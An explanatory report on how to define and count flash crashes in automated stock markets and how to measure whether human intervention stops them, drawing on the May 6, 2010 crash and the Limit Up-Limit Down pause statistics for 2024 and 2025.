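# Flash crashes and human override in automated markets: how to measure how often crashes happen and whether people can stop them

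## What has to be measured, and who can stop automated trading

A flash crash is a large price move that happens within seconds or minutes, mostly reverses soon afterwards, and has no news to explain it. Most are falls, but the term also covers sudden jumps that reverse, unless the text says otherwise. In the best-known case, on May 6, 2010, the broad US market fell sharply and then, at 2:45 p.m., began to rebound almost as sharply (Korsmo, 2014, *High-Frequency Trading*). Smaller versions, called mini flash crashes, hit single stocks and are usually over within about two seconds.

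Programs now do much of the trading in stock markets, so it matters how often flash crashes happen and whether people can stop automated trading that has gone wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the country's securities markets, publishes a lot of trading data but no known count of crashes or of successful human interventions. Anyone who wants those counts has to build them from other records, and the results depend heavily on how they define a crash and a successful intervention.

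### How an electronic market sets a price

An investor places an order with a broker, who routes it to a trading center, which SEC staff describe as an exchange, an alternative trading system or an off-exchange market maker. The two basic types of order are limit orders, which set the worst price the investor will accept, and market orders, which take whatever price is available. Limit orders that have not yet traded wait in the order book, a list of bids to buy and offers to sell, arranged by price. The highest bid and lowest offer are called the best bid and best offer. Because one stock trades in many places, traders also watch the national best bid and offer, which the Congressional Research Service defines as the best prevailing prices across trading venues.

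Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. To see how it can fail, suppose the waiting bids for a stock are for 300 shares at $20.00, 500 at $19.99, 400 at $19.95 and 800 at $19.40. A market order to sell 2,000 shares uses up all of them, and the last 800 shares trade at $19.40, 3 percent below the first. If new bids then arrive at $19.98, the next sale happens there, and the price has dropped and almost fully recovered without any news about the company. If instead the traders behind the three highest bids cancel them just before a sell order arrives, an order for only 100 shares is enough to cause a trade at $19.40.

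Many of those bids come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small difference between the two prices. A witness before the Senate Homeland Security Committee described them as traders who buy on dips and sell on the rebound, typically for a small fraction of a penny per share, using computers inside the exchanges' data centers. At that margin, a loss of 60 cents on one share cancels the profit on hundreds. The witness also said that when these traders detect a fault in their data feeds, they stop trading until they can work out what is wrong. Stopping is prudent for each firm, but if several stop at once, most of the bids can disappear within a second.

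Automated trading is trading in which a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. The fastest automated traders are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) puts the speeds at microseconds or milliseconds and notes that no universal or legal definition exists, so two studies of the same trades can report different amounts of high-frequency trading. In 2018 Congress required a staff report on the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading. SEC staff (2020) found that it improves liquidity in normal conditions, but that some algorithms may make stressed markets worse.

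### Four tests for a flash crash

The working definition comes down to four tests, and an event has to pass all of them.

1. **Size.** The move is large for that security. A 1 percent change is an event for a broad index and nothing much for a thinly traded small company.
2. **Speed.** The move takes seconds or minutes.
3. **Reversal.** Most of the move comes back soon afterwards. Without this test, every fast and permanent repricing would count.
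4. **No news.** No announcement, data release or outside event explains the move.

Two cases from early 2013 show how the tests apply. According to CNN Money's *Mini flash crashes*, shares of U.S. Silica, an industrial products company, dropped 9 percent in less than two seconds on February 14 and returned to near their earlier level within minutes. Nearly 200,000 shares changed hands in the minute of the drop, roughly 100 times as many as in any other minute that day. Hanesbrands, a clothing maker, fell 3 percent in under half a second on February 5 and quickly rebounded. CNN Money reported no news that would explain either drop, and both look like clear cases of a flash crash.

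Apple's case is harder to classify. On January 25 its stock fell nearly 2 percent in the last minute of trading and regained more than half of that in the final few seconds. It counts as a flash crash only if 2 percent is a large move for Apple and "more than half" counts as "most". An analyst who requires three quarters of the move to reverse might have to exclude it, because the market closed before the price could recover further. A crash count therefore means very little unless its thresholds are reported with it.

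The news test needs the most judgment. Size, speed and reversal can be calculated from time-stamped prices, but nobody can prove that there was no news, only that a search of certain sources over a certain period found none. Real news can also set off a price move that overshoots and then partly reverses.

### A large fall that was not a flash crash: November 5, 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.36 percent on November 5, 2026. finanzen.net's *Minuszeichen in New York* (2026) gives a previous close of 7,688.62, a low of 7,350.35 and a close of 7,353.73. The index lost 334.89 points in its worst day since April 2025, according to the Associated Press's closing report, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, which gives the same close.

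The day's fall easily meets the size test but was too slow to meet the speed test. The index opened 0.12 percent down. It was down 3.2 percent by late morning, according to AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026), and about 3.5 percent around 12:26 p.m., according to Global News' *AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling and erases midterm rally gains*. With an hour of trading left, it was down 3.6 percent. The fall took the whole session, so a person at a trading desk had hours to think about it.

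It also fails on reversal, because the index lost 338.27 points from the previous close to the low and regained only 3.38, or 1 percent, by the end of the day. There was also plenty of news. CNA's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* cites worries that expensive borrowing would slow construction of AI data centers, and Democratic midterm victories that raised the possibility of forced pauses in building them. McGeever, in *Trading Day*, likewise describes investors reassessing their initial, benign reaction to the election.

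The day is a useful contrast because rule-based selling seems to have played a real part in it. The Greek business site ot.gr, relaying Bloomberg's analysis, reports that individual investors sold in the first half hour, followed by hedge funds and conventional fund managers, and then by funds that trade by formula. A strategist at the bank Nomura estimated that volatility-control funds, which cut their holdings when prices swing more, had to sell about $61 billion of stock, and that options dealers would sell about $7 billion more for every further 1 percent fall. The Straits Times' *Wall Street fear gauge soars as ‘steamroller’ shows up*, a Reuters report, puts expected sales near the close by leveraged exchange-traded funds, which must rebalance each day to keep their promised multiple of an index's return, at about $47 billion. That would be the second-largest such amount in Nomura's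 data since 2006.

These are one bank's estimates, at least partly from the middle of the session, not totals from trade records. Even if they are accurate, they do not make the day a flash crash. Whether a move passes the four tests is a separate question from who or what caused it. Automated selling can feed a slow decline that has an obvious cause, and a person's typing mistake can set off a two-second crash. An analyst who treats the two questions as one will find automation behind every crash by definition.

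### Who can stop automated trading

People can step in at four levels. At each of them some controls need a person's decision and others do not.

| Level | What a person can decide to do | What acts without a decision at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Cancel a program's orders, change its settings or switch it off | Price and size limits inside the program |
| Firm | Use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Checks that reject oversized orders; loss limits that shut down a strategy |
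| Exchange | Halt a stock, or cancel trades at plainly wrong prices | Price bands and trading pauses |
| Regulator | Order a suspension of trading | Market-wide circuit breakers, which regulators approve and exchanges run |

The middle column lists human override, which means that a person stops, changes or reverses automated trading during or after an event. The right-hand column lists automatic control, which means that a limit people set in advance takes effect without further human action. The same device can belong in either column. A kill switch, for example, is human override when a risk manager presses it and automatic control when it trips at a preset loss.

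South Korea supplied a clean example of automatic control the day after Wall Street's fall. The country's KOSPI index dropped more than 8 percent during the session, which triggered a 20-minute halt, and it closed down 3.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points*. It would be easy to file this as a case of people stopping a crash. But the threshold set off the halt, and the people who chose the threshold had done so beforehand, with no knowledge of that morning. (The recovery does not show that the halt worked, either, since prices might have turned anyway.)

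The distinction between automatic and human stops matters because automatic controls act far more readily than people do. Suppose automatic pauses end 90 out of 100 events. In the other 10, a person has the authority and the means to act, and succeeds in 3. An analyst who counts every stop as an intervention would report a success rate of 93 percent, although people stopped 3 of the 10 events in which they could act.

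Many events are also too short for anyone to intervene. Two seconds is not enough time to notice a falling price, judge whether the fall is real and act. Exchanges can sometimes halt trading or cancel trades afterward, but CNN Money reported that none of the 2013 trades met their criteria for either, even though one of the stocks had fallen 9 percent.

A market maker that switches off its programs protects itself, but it also withdraws its bids from the order book, which can make the price fall faster. The trader may consider the decision a success even if it harms the market, so an intervention needs a stated aim before anyone can score it.

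### The three quantities

The first target is a rate:

**crash rate = number of flash crashes ÷ number of stock-days observed**

A stock-day is one security on one trading day. Active traders told CNN Money in 2013 that there were at least a dozen mini flash crashes a day. A dozen a day is one crash per 400 stock-days if the market is counted as 4,800 securities, and one per 667 if it is counted as 8,000. The rate is 40 percent lower in the second case for the same number of crashes, so any reported rate needs a list of the securities it covers. The figure of a dozen is also only an impression, and one of the traders in the article had stopped tracking these crashes because there were so many.

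The second target is a time. It starts from the recovery ratio, the share of the move that has reversed by a given moment:

**recovery ratio = (price now − extreme price) ÷ (starting price − extreme price)**

**recovery time = time from the extreme price until the recovery ratio first reaches a stated share**

The extreme price is the low in a crash and the high in an upward spike, and the formula works for both. The stated share might be 50 or 90 percent. The recovery of liquidity has to be timed separately, because the price can recover while the order book is still thin.

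The sell-off of November 5 shows why the word "first" is needed. Its recovery ratio was 1 percent at that day's close. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 11/17/2026* (2026) gives a close of 7,340.53 on November 17, down 221.14 points on the week, so the index closed at 7,561.67 on Friday, November 13. By then it had made up 62 percent of the fall, which means a 50 percent recovery took at most six trading days. Two trading days later, the index closed below the low of November 5.

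The third target is a success rate:

**success rate = successful human interventions ÷ intervention opportunities**

An intervention opportunity is a crash in which a person had the authority and the means to act before it ended. The success rate is the share of these opportunities in which a person stopped the crash. It excludes automatic stops, as well as crashes that last only two seconds, which are too short for a person to act. Cancelling trades after prices have recovered is also human override, but it should be counted separately because it repairs damage after the crash is over. The success rate should be reported with the share of all crashes that offered an opportunity. If 1,000 crashes include 10 opportunities and 3 successes, people succeeded in 30 percent of opportunities but stopped only 0.3 percent of all crashes.

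The SEC publishes some of the data needed for the first formula. It offers a daily file for more than 4,800 securities from 2012 onward, and the federal data catalog's page for *Metrics by Individual Security* lists quarterly files through the end of 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's data service WRDS distributes the same metrics and says they cover over 8,000 securities. The columns give each stock's daily trades, cancellations and volumes, along with ranks for characteristics such as size and volatility. These are enough to count stock-days and roughly estimate how much algorithmic trading each stock had. The columns contain no prices or crash counts, so nobody can use them to find a two-second crash.

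The SEC holds much of the data needed to find crashes and time recoveries. Its MIDAS data system collects a billion records a day from the exchanges' feeds and the consolidated tapes, and the SEC publishes aggregates, as The National Law Review's *SEC launches public website analyzing exchange data* explains. The published series include no crash counts or recovery times. Researchers who buy trade and quote data can calculate both.

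No known public record gives the success rate at any of the four levels. The Senior Supervisors Group (2015), made up of staff from supervisory agencies in ten countries and the European Union, described how large firms monitor and control their algorithms during the trading day and suggested questions for supervisors. It did not record when people used those controls. Firms may keep logs, but a trader who shuts down a faulty program after ten seconds has little reason to tell anyone, while a failure that costs a firm a lot of money is likely to end up in a regulator's file. Opportunities to intervene that people missed without noticing are probably not recorded anywhere.

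## Reconstructing one crash: May 6, 2010

May 6, 2010 is the best-documented flash crash. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, spent nearly five months reconstructing it. Their main account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), dated September 30. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces most of its executive summary, including the clock times. The CFTC and SEC's earlier *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the work was slow because a few hours of trading produced millions of trades, and firms and exchanges had no standard format for recording them. The same method can be used for smaller events, although nobody will put that much effort into a two-second drop in one stock.

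### How the futures market ran out of buyers

Prices had been falling since the morning on worries about Greek government debt. The SEC's chairman later testified that the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 161 points, about 1.5 percent, by 2:00 p.m. Eastern time. By 2:30 it was down about 2.5 percent. Waiting bids for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

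At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the stocks it held. The New York Times, quoted in the blog post, named the group as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 4,500, and if volume doubled, so did the target.

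A rule like that works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. On May 6 much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, who at first built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Then they began trading with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holding. The extra volume made the program sell faster, although hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep.

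By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At that average pace, it could have used up the remaining bids by itself in 23 seconds.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent, to its low of 1,056 |
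| 2:45:28 | An automatic control pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Prices of more than 300 stocks and funds go far out of line and come back |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |
| After the close | Exchanges agree to cancel more than 20,000 trades |

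The percentages in such a timeline need checking against each other. Falls of 3 percent and 1.7 percent compound to about 4.7 percent, but the staff put the drop from 2:41 to 2:45:27 at more than 5 percent. The two smaller figures don't cover the first 13 seconds of 2:45, and rounding may also explain part of the gap.

The event passes all four tests from the previous section. The major indexes fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then closed about 3 percent below the previous day's close, higher than where the plunge had started. Greek debt explains the slow decline earlier in the day, but no announcement explains the plunge. In its preliminary findings, the staff also reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, though it could not completely rule them out.

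### How the crash spread to single stocks

Arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into the stock market. They profit from price differences between nearly identical assets, so they bought the cheaper E-mini while selling shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. SPY fell more than 6 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

At about 2:45 many market makers' systems paused because prices had moved past preset limits. Bids disappeared from some stocks just as the broad market started to recover. Sell orders kept coming, many of them stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders once a price falls to a chosen level. Some of these orders could be filled only against stub quotes, which are bids as low as a penny that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote and never expect to trade on.

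*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares of Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The recovery ratio is (39.51 − 0.01) ÷ (39.98 − 0.01), or 99 percent, about a minute after the low.

Most securities were less affected. More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. According to the preliminary findings, about 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent at some point. If that percentage applies to all of the almost 8,000 securities that traded, about 1,100 fell that far. Just over 300 securities had trades at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 price.

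May 6 could add one crash, 300 crashes or 1,100 crashes to a count, depending on the unit and the threshold. Traders in 2013 described a dozen crashes a day, and at that rate 1,100 would take about 90 trading days. It makes more sense to enter the day once as a market-wide event and list the affected securities under it, so that one afternoon doesn't dominate a year's figures. The list should come from the original data, because summaries introduce errors. For example, WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that about 8,000 stocks fell by 5 to 15 percent, but the staff wrote only that *many* of the almost 8,000 did.

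### What the automatic controls changed

The five-second pause came from Stop Logic, a control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades. It pauses trading when the latest trade would set off stop orders that could push the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini, that range was 6 index points either way, or about 0.6 percent at the day's low. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place, and an auction then set the reopening price (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, *Journal of Finance*, 2017).

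Selling pressure eased during those five seconds, buying interest grew, and the price steadied when trading resumed, so the pause may have stopped the crash. Aldrich and colleagues point to something else that happened at almost the same moment. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the public data feed later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Buyers may have come back because they could now tell old prices from current ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and they allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

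The price recovered even though the big seller stayed in the market. The program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, in roughly six minutes, which was about two and a half times its average pace during the decline. By then, more buyers had arrived and could absorb the sales.

The effect of automatic controls is harder to judge in single stocks. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism that slowed trading in a stock so that more orders could arrive, but other exchanges kept trading the stock at full speed. Some people told the staff that the slowdown sent sell orders to venues with even fewer bids, while others believed that it attracted buyers and softened the fall. The preliminary findings did not settle the question.

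### What people changed

At market-making firms, trading systems paused automatically, and traders and risk managers then had to decide whether to restart them. They worried that their price data might be wrong, that exchanges might later cancel some of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions, or that there might have been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed with a wider gap between their bids and offers. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could handle only some of their usual securities. A significant number stayed out altogether.

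Staying out of the market was a form of human override that protected the firms but left some stocks with only stub quotes. The same people helped end the crash by returning once they had checked their data and systems, and by about 3:00 p.m. most securities were trading at sensible prices again.

Someone at the mutual fund could have stopped the selling program at any time in the 13 minutes between its start and the low, but nobody did before it had sold the full amount. The fund's most important decision came earlier, when it chose how to sell. It could have arranged a private block trade, entered orders by hand or used an algorithm that accounted for price. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm the fund used, but Waddell & Reed was responsible for setting the parameters, according to the New York Times.

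Two exchanges also acted before the plunge, invoking a rule that lets an exchange bypass another that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. In the minutes before 2:40, they stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a large trading venue for exchange-traded funds. To identify the first human action of the day, we would need to know whether staff or software invoked the rule.

After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, agreed to cancel every trade priced 60 percent or more above or below the security's 2:40 p.m. price. If a stock had traded at $40 at 2:40, for example, a sale at $16 was canceled but one at $16.01 was not. About 70 percent of the listed securities with declines that large were exchange-traded funds. The cancellations undid losses for some investors and gains for others, but they came too late to affect the crash.

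### The dispute over the cause

The staff concluded that one large, badly executed sale set off the crash in a market that was already under stress. They relied on trading records, order books and interviews with trading firms. Their most useful figures cover traders who wanted to take or hedge a lasting position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers in that group sold more than 80,000 E-mini contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The fund's program sold 35,000, which was more than the gap. If everyone else had acted the same way without the program, the group would have bought slightly more contracts than it sold. But some traders must have been reacting to the falling price, so they probably would have acted differently.

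An earlier sale by the same fund also supports the staff's account. Within the previous 12 months, the fund had run another program at least as large, using a mix of manual orders and algorithms that considered price, time and volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6. This suggests that the method of selling mattered a great deal, although the market was also much more fragile that afternoon.

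Kirilenko and colleagues used CME's confidential records of every regular E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, 2010, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classified as middlemen the accounts that never built up large positions on the first three days and kept returning to their usual holdings, then followed those accounts through the crash. Together, the middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The most active, which the study labels high-frequency traders, adjusted their holdings to price changes during the crash just as they had on the days before, while the slower middlemen changed their behavior.

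These results fit the staff's description of fast traders passing contracts around, but they make that behavior look less unusual. The high-frequency traders traded as they did every day, which did not help during the crash. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The staff had used an early version of the same research for part of their account, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

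Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a different explanation in *The Flash Crash*. A seller of E-mini contracts can normally draw on buyers in every linked market, because arbitrageurs connect them. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that these connections broke, which left the fund selling to the few buyers in one market. They had data from Waddell & Reed and order-book records at 25-millisecond intervals. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they found that prices stopped matching across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. Their abstract describes the evidence only as "suggestive".

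This clashes with what arbitrage firms told the staff, which was that they were still buying the E-mini and selling stocks as prices plunged. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the staff also thought that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough in the last seconds before the low. It is still disputed whether the links failed and prices then collapsed, or prices moved too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up. The fund's data helped settle a narrower disagreement. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade in this way.

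In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading so that others misread supply and demand. He allegedly placed large sell orders in the E-mini at prices too far from the market to trade. An expert statement for the CFTC suggested that the resulting imbalance between sell and buy orders may have helped cause the crash. The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used cannot be used to test this, because they don't include orders that never traded.

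Aldrich and colleagues tested this explanation using every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini order book. They found that sell orders deep in the book piled up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the charges. But they found little or no relationship between such imbalances and later prices, and any effects were minuscule. They therefore sided with the staff's explanation and built a simulation in which a large sale in poor conditions produces a similar crash. The simulation shows only that the crash could have happened this way. The researchers also concede that some programs may have watched the deep orders and left the market because of them. The charges don't settle whether the orders caused the crash, because a court can find orders illegal without deciding what effect they had.

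### What to record for each event

The same fields work for a market-wide crash and for a two-second drop in one stock. Some of them will often stay blank.

| Field | What to enter | Entry for May 6, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Time, price and the rule used to choose them | 2:41 p.m., E-mini at roughly 1,112 (worked back from a 5 percent fall) |
| Low | Time and price | Just before 2:45:28 p.m., at 1,056 |
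| Recovery time | Time from the low to a stated recovery ratio | About 10 or 23 minutes to a near-full recovery, depending on the source |
| First control to act | Name, time and what it did | In futures, CME's pause at 2:45:28 |
| First person to act | Role, time, decision and aim | In stocks, staff at market-making firms after 2:45, exact time unknown |
| Trades cancelled | Number, price rule and who decided | More than 20,000, at prices 60 percent or more from the 2:40 level, by the exchanges and FINRA |
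| Cause and confidence | Each claim, its evidence, a confidence level and a date | See below |

The two recovery times show why there needs to be a rule for when a crash starts. Aldrich and colleagues date the abrupt decline from about 2:42 and find a full recovery by 2:55, while the staff find that the E-mini had only nearly recovered by 3:08. They probably measured from different starting prices. The E-mini was already falling before the plunge, so a later start means a lower price to recover to.

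Every time also needs a time zone, because CME's trading system runs on Central time and the New York exchanges run on Eastern. Kirilenko and colleagues, quoting the staff report, label the 2:32 start of the sale as Central time, but it was Eastern. Anyone who matched trades to that label would look an hour too late.

The cause field needs a date because the evidence changes. In 2010 an analyst at the research firm Aite Group told WatersTechnology that there had been no market manipulation, and less than five years later the US government alleged that there had. The field also needs a separate confidence level for each claim. For May 6, confidence could be high that bids ran out, first in futures and then in some stocks; moderate that the fund's program set off the plunge; and low that the plunge would not have happened without Sarao's orders.

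## Counting with the reports filed with the SEC

Reconstructing every crash in as much detail as the one on May 6, 2010 would take far too long for a yearly count, so it is quicker to start from a count that exchanges already publish. Since April 2013, US exchanges have run the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which keeps trades in each stock inside a moving price range and pauses trading when prices stay at the edge of that range. The exchanges wrote the plan in response to the 2010 crash, and they have to publish how often it stops trading. The figures are free and cover nearly every US-listed stock and fund, but they count pauses, and most of the work is in using them to count flash crashes.

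### How the price bands work

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) attaches the plan's full text. During regular trading hours (9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Eastern time), the plan works in five steps.

1. **Reference price.** A central data processor averages the prices of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The average replaces the current reference price only if the two differ by at least 1 percent, and each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.
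2. **Price bands.** The processor adds a set percentage to the reference price to get the upper band and subtracts it to get the lower band. Trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands.
3. **Limit state.** A stock enters a limit state when its best offer falls to the lower band or its best bid rises to the upper band. Trades can still happen at the band itself.
4. **Fifteen seconds.** If traders fill or cancel all the orders quoted at the band within 15 seconds, the limit state ends and the processor calculates new bands.
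5. **Trading pause.** If they don't, the exchange that lists the stock must pause it everywhere for five minutes. Traders can still enter and see orders. The exchange then tries to reopen the stock, normally with an auction, and the reopening price becomes the next reference price.

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large companies, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains everything else except rights and warrants, which the plan doesn't cover.

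| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The percentages that set the price bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or less. A leveraged fund's bands are wider in proportion to its leverage ratio.

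The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00. Its bands are 5 percent below and above that price, at $23.75 and $26.25. If a large sell order uses up every bid down to $23.75 and the unsold shares remain there as an offer, the stock enters a limit state. Trading continues if buyers take all the offered shares within 15 seconds, but the stock pauses if even 200 are left.

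The listing exchange can also pause a stock in a straddle state if trading looks abnormal. A stock is in a straddle state when its best bid is below the lower band or its best offer is above the upper one, but it is not in a limit state. In the LULD Plan's example, the bands are $9.50 and $10.50 and the best bid is below $9.50, where nobody can trade against it. The annual figures combine these discretionary pauses, which can be cases of human override, with the automatic pauses that occur after 15 seconds.

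### From a yearly count to a rate

The committee submitted its latest annual report, which covers 2025, on May 5, 2026. The figures for 2026 are due in 2027.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | −0.6 points |
| Stock-days | 2,637,906 | 2,749,666 | +4.2% |
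| Pauses per 10,000 stock-days | 33.3 | 39.1 | +17.5% |

The last two rows need some arithmetic. The committee lists stock-days separately for five groups of securities, and adding the groups gives the totals. For 2025 the rate is 10,763 ÷ 2,749,666 × 10,000, or 39.1, which is one pause for every 255 stock-days. (The committee's daily averages for 2024 imply 251 trading days and its stock-days imply 252, so the pause count may lack a day. That would change the 2024 rate by only about 0.1.)

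The numerator and the denominator have to cover the same securities. The SEC's public daily file covers more than 4,800 securities, while the committee's stock-days average about 11,000 securities a day. Dividing the 10,763 pauses by 4,800 securities and 250 days would give 90 pauses per 10,000 stock-days, more than twice the correct rate, because many of the paused securities aren't in the smaller file.

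Even the correct rate depends on the mix of securities traded. Stock-days for exchange-traded products, mostly funds, rose 18 percent in 2025, while stock-days for everything else fell 3 percent. Trading in exchange-traded products seldom pauses, so this shift lowered the overall rate. Without them, there were about 50 pauses per 10,000 stock-days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, a rise of about 23 percent. For holders of ordinary shares, the raw count happens to describe the change better than the overall rate does.

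Pause rates differ much more between groups of stocks than between years. In 2025, Tier 1 stocks had about 4 pauses per 10,000 stock-days, Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more had about 69, and Tier 2 stocks below 75 cents had about 260. Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more account for most of the pauses because they make up 41 percent of all securities.

The LULD Operating Committee puts that group's share of all pauses in 2025 at about 65 percent, but the true figure is probably nearer 70. The committee's breakdown by group adds up to 46.4 pauses a day, while its main table gives 43.1. The group's 30.6 daily pauses are 66 percent of the first total and 71 percent of the second. For 2024 the two tables agree, and the share is 70 percent. The error is probably in the column for Tier 2 stocks between $0.75 and $3.00, where three of the medians for 2025 are identical to the averages. An analyst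 who compared the reported 65 percent with the 2024 share would find a decline that probably didn't happen.

Pauses are also concentrated in a small number of volatile stock-days. The committee measures quote volatility as the average change, from one second to the next, in the midpoint between the best bid and best offer. Multiplying its stock-day counts by its average pauses shows that about 88 percent of the pauses in 2025 came from Tier 2 stocks on days when this change averaged at least 2.5 hundredths of a percent, which made up 1.8 percent of all stock-days. A stock that hits its band will look volatile that day, so the measure partly reflects the pause and can't be treated as its cause. Because the pauses are so concentrated, the average of 39.1 describes the risk of very few stocks.

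### Why a pause is not a flash crash

To count as a flash crash, a price move must be large and fast, reverse itself, and have no news behind it. A pause shows only that the price moved a fair distance from its five-minute average and that orders then sat at the price band for 15 seconds. The annual report doesn't separate pauses by whether the price fell or rose, whether there was news, or whether the move reversed. If a drug company announces a failed trial and its stock permanently drops 40 percent, trading in the stock may pause several times on the way down, and each pause adds one to the total.

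The exchanges designed the pauses for that sort of case. When the SEC made the plan permanent in 2019, it described the pauses as a way to accommodate "more fundamental price moves" rather than erroneous trades or momentary gaps in liquidity. The bands and the 15-second wait are meant to handle the momentary gaps. A mini flash crash is such a gap, so if the plan works as intended, most mini flash crashes should end without a pause.

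A count of limit states can include brief gaps that a count of pauses misses, but it can also count one episode many times. About 86,000 of the 97,195 limit states in 2025 ended without a pause, and some of them must have been gaps that buyers quickly filled. In Tier 1 stocks, only about 2 percent of limit states became pauses. However, a stock can enter and leave the state repeatedly as traders cancel orders at the band and replace them. In 2024, Tier 1 stocks had 28 stock-days at the highest level of quote volatility. Those days averaged 135 limit states each and accounted for roughly half of the year's limit states in Tier 1 stocks.

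Neither count includes crashes that stay inside the bands. Hanesbrands' 3 percent fall in February 2013, two months before the plan began, would not have reached a band in either tier. U.S. Silica's 9 percent fall in under two seconds would have stopped at a 5 percent band, but the same fall in a Tier 2 stock above $3 would not appear in these records. The plan also covers only regular trading hours, although the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds price bands without automatic pauses for overnight trading, expected from December 6, 2026.

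The number of flash crashes could be higher or lower than the number of pauses, because the count of pauses includes thousands of events that are probably something else and leaves out an unknown number of real crashes.

### Filtering the pauses

An analyst can still use pauses to find the larger crashes. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange publish lists of trading halts that give each stock's symbol, the times at which trading stopped and resumed, and the reason. Nasdaq's list uses the code LUDP for a volatility pause and LUDS for one declared in a straddle state, so an analyst can separate out the discretionary pauses, which the annual figures combine with the rest. An analyst who also has trade and quote data, which are usually not free, can apply a filter like this one.

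1. **Collect the pauses and check the total.** Keep the volatility codes and drop halts for news, for new listings or for missing company filings. The total for 2025 should be close to 10,763. A large gap means that the lists overlap or that a listing exchange is missing.
2. **Merge repeats.** Treat pauses in the same stock as one event if each begins within, say, 30 minutes of the previous reopening. Otherwise a stock that pauses five times on one piece of news will count as five events.
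3. **Find the direction.** A limit state at the lower band means a fall, and one at the upper band means a rise. Keep both, but report them separately.
4. **Measure the speed.** Find the last price before the move began and the time the stock took to reach the band. Drop events that took longer than the chosen limit, such as five minutes.
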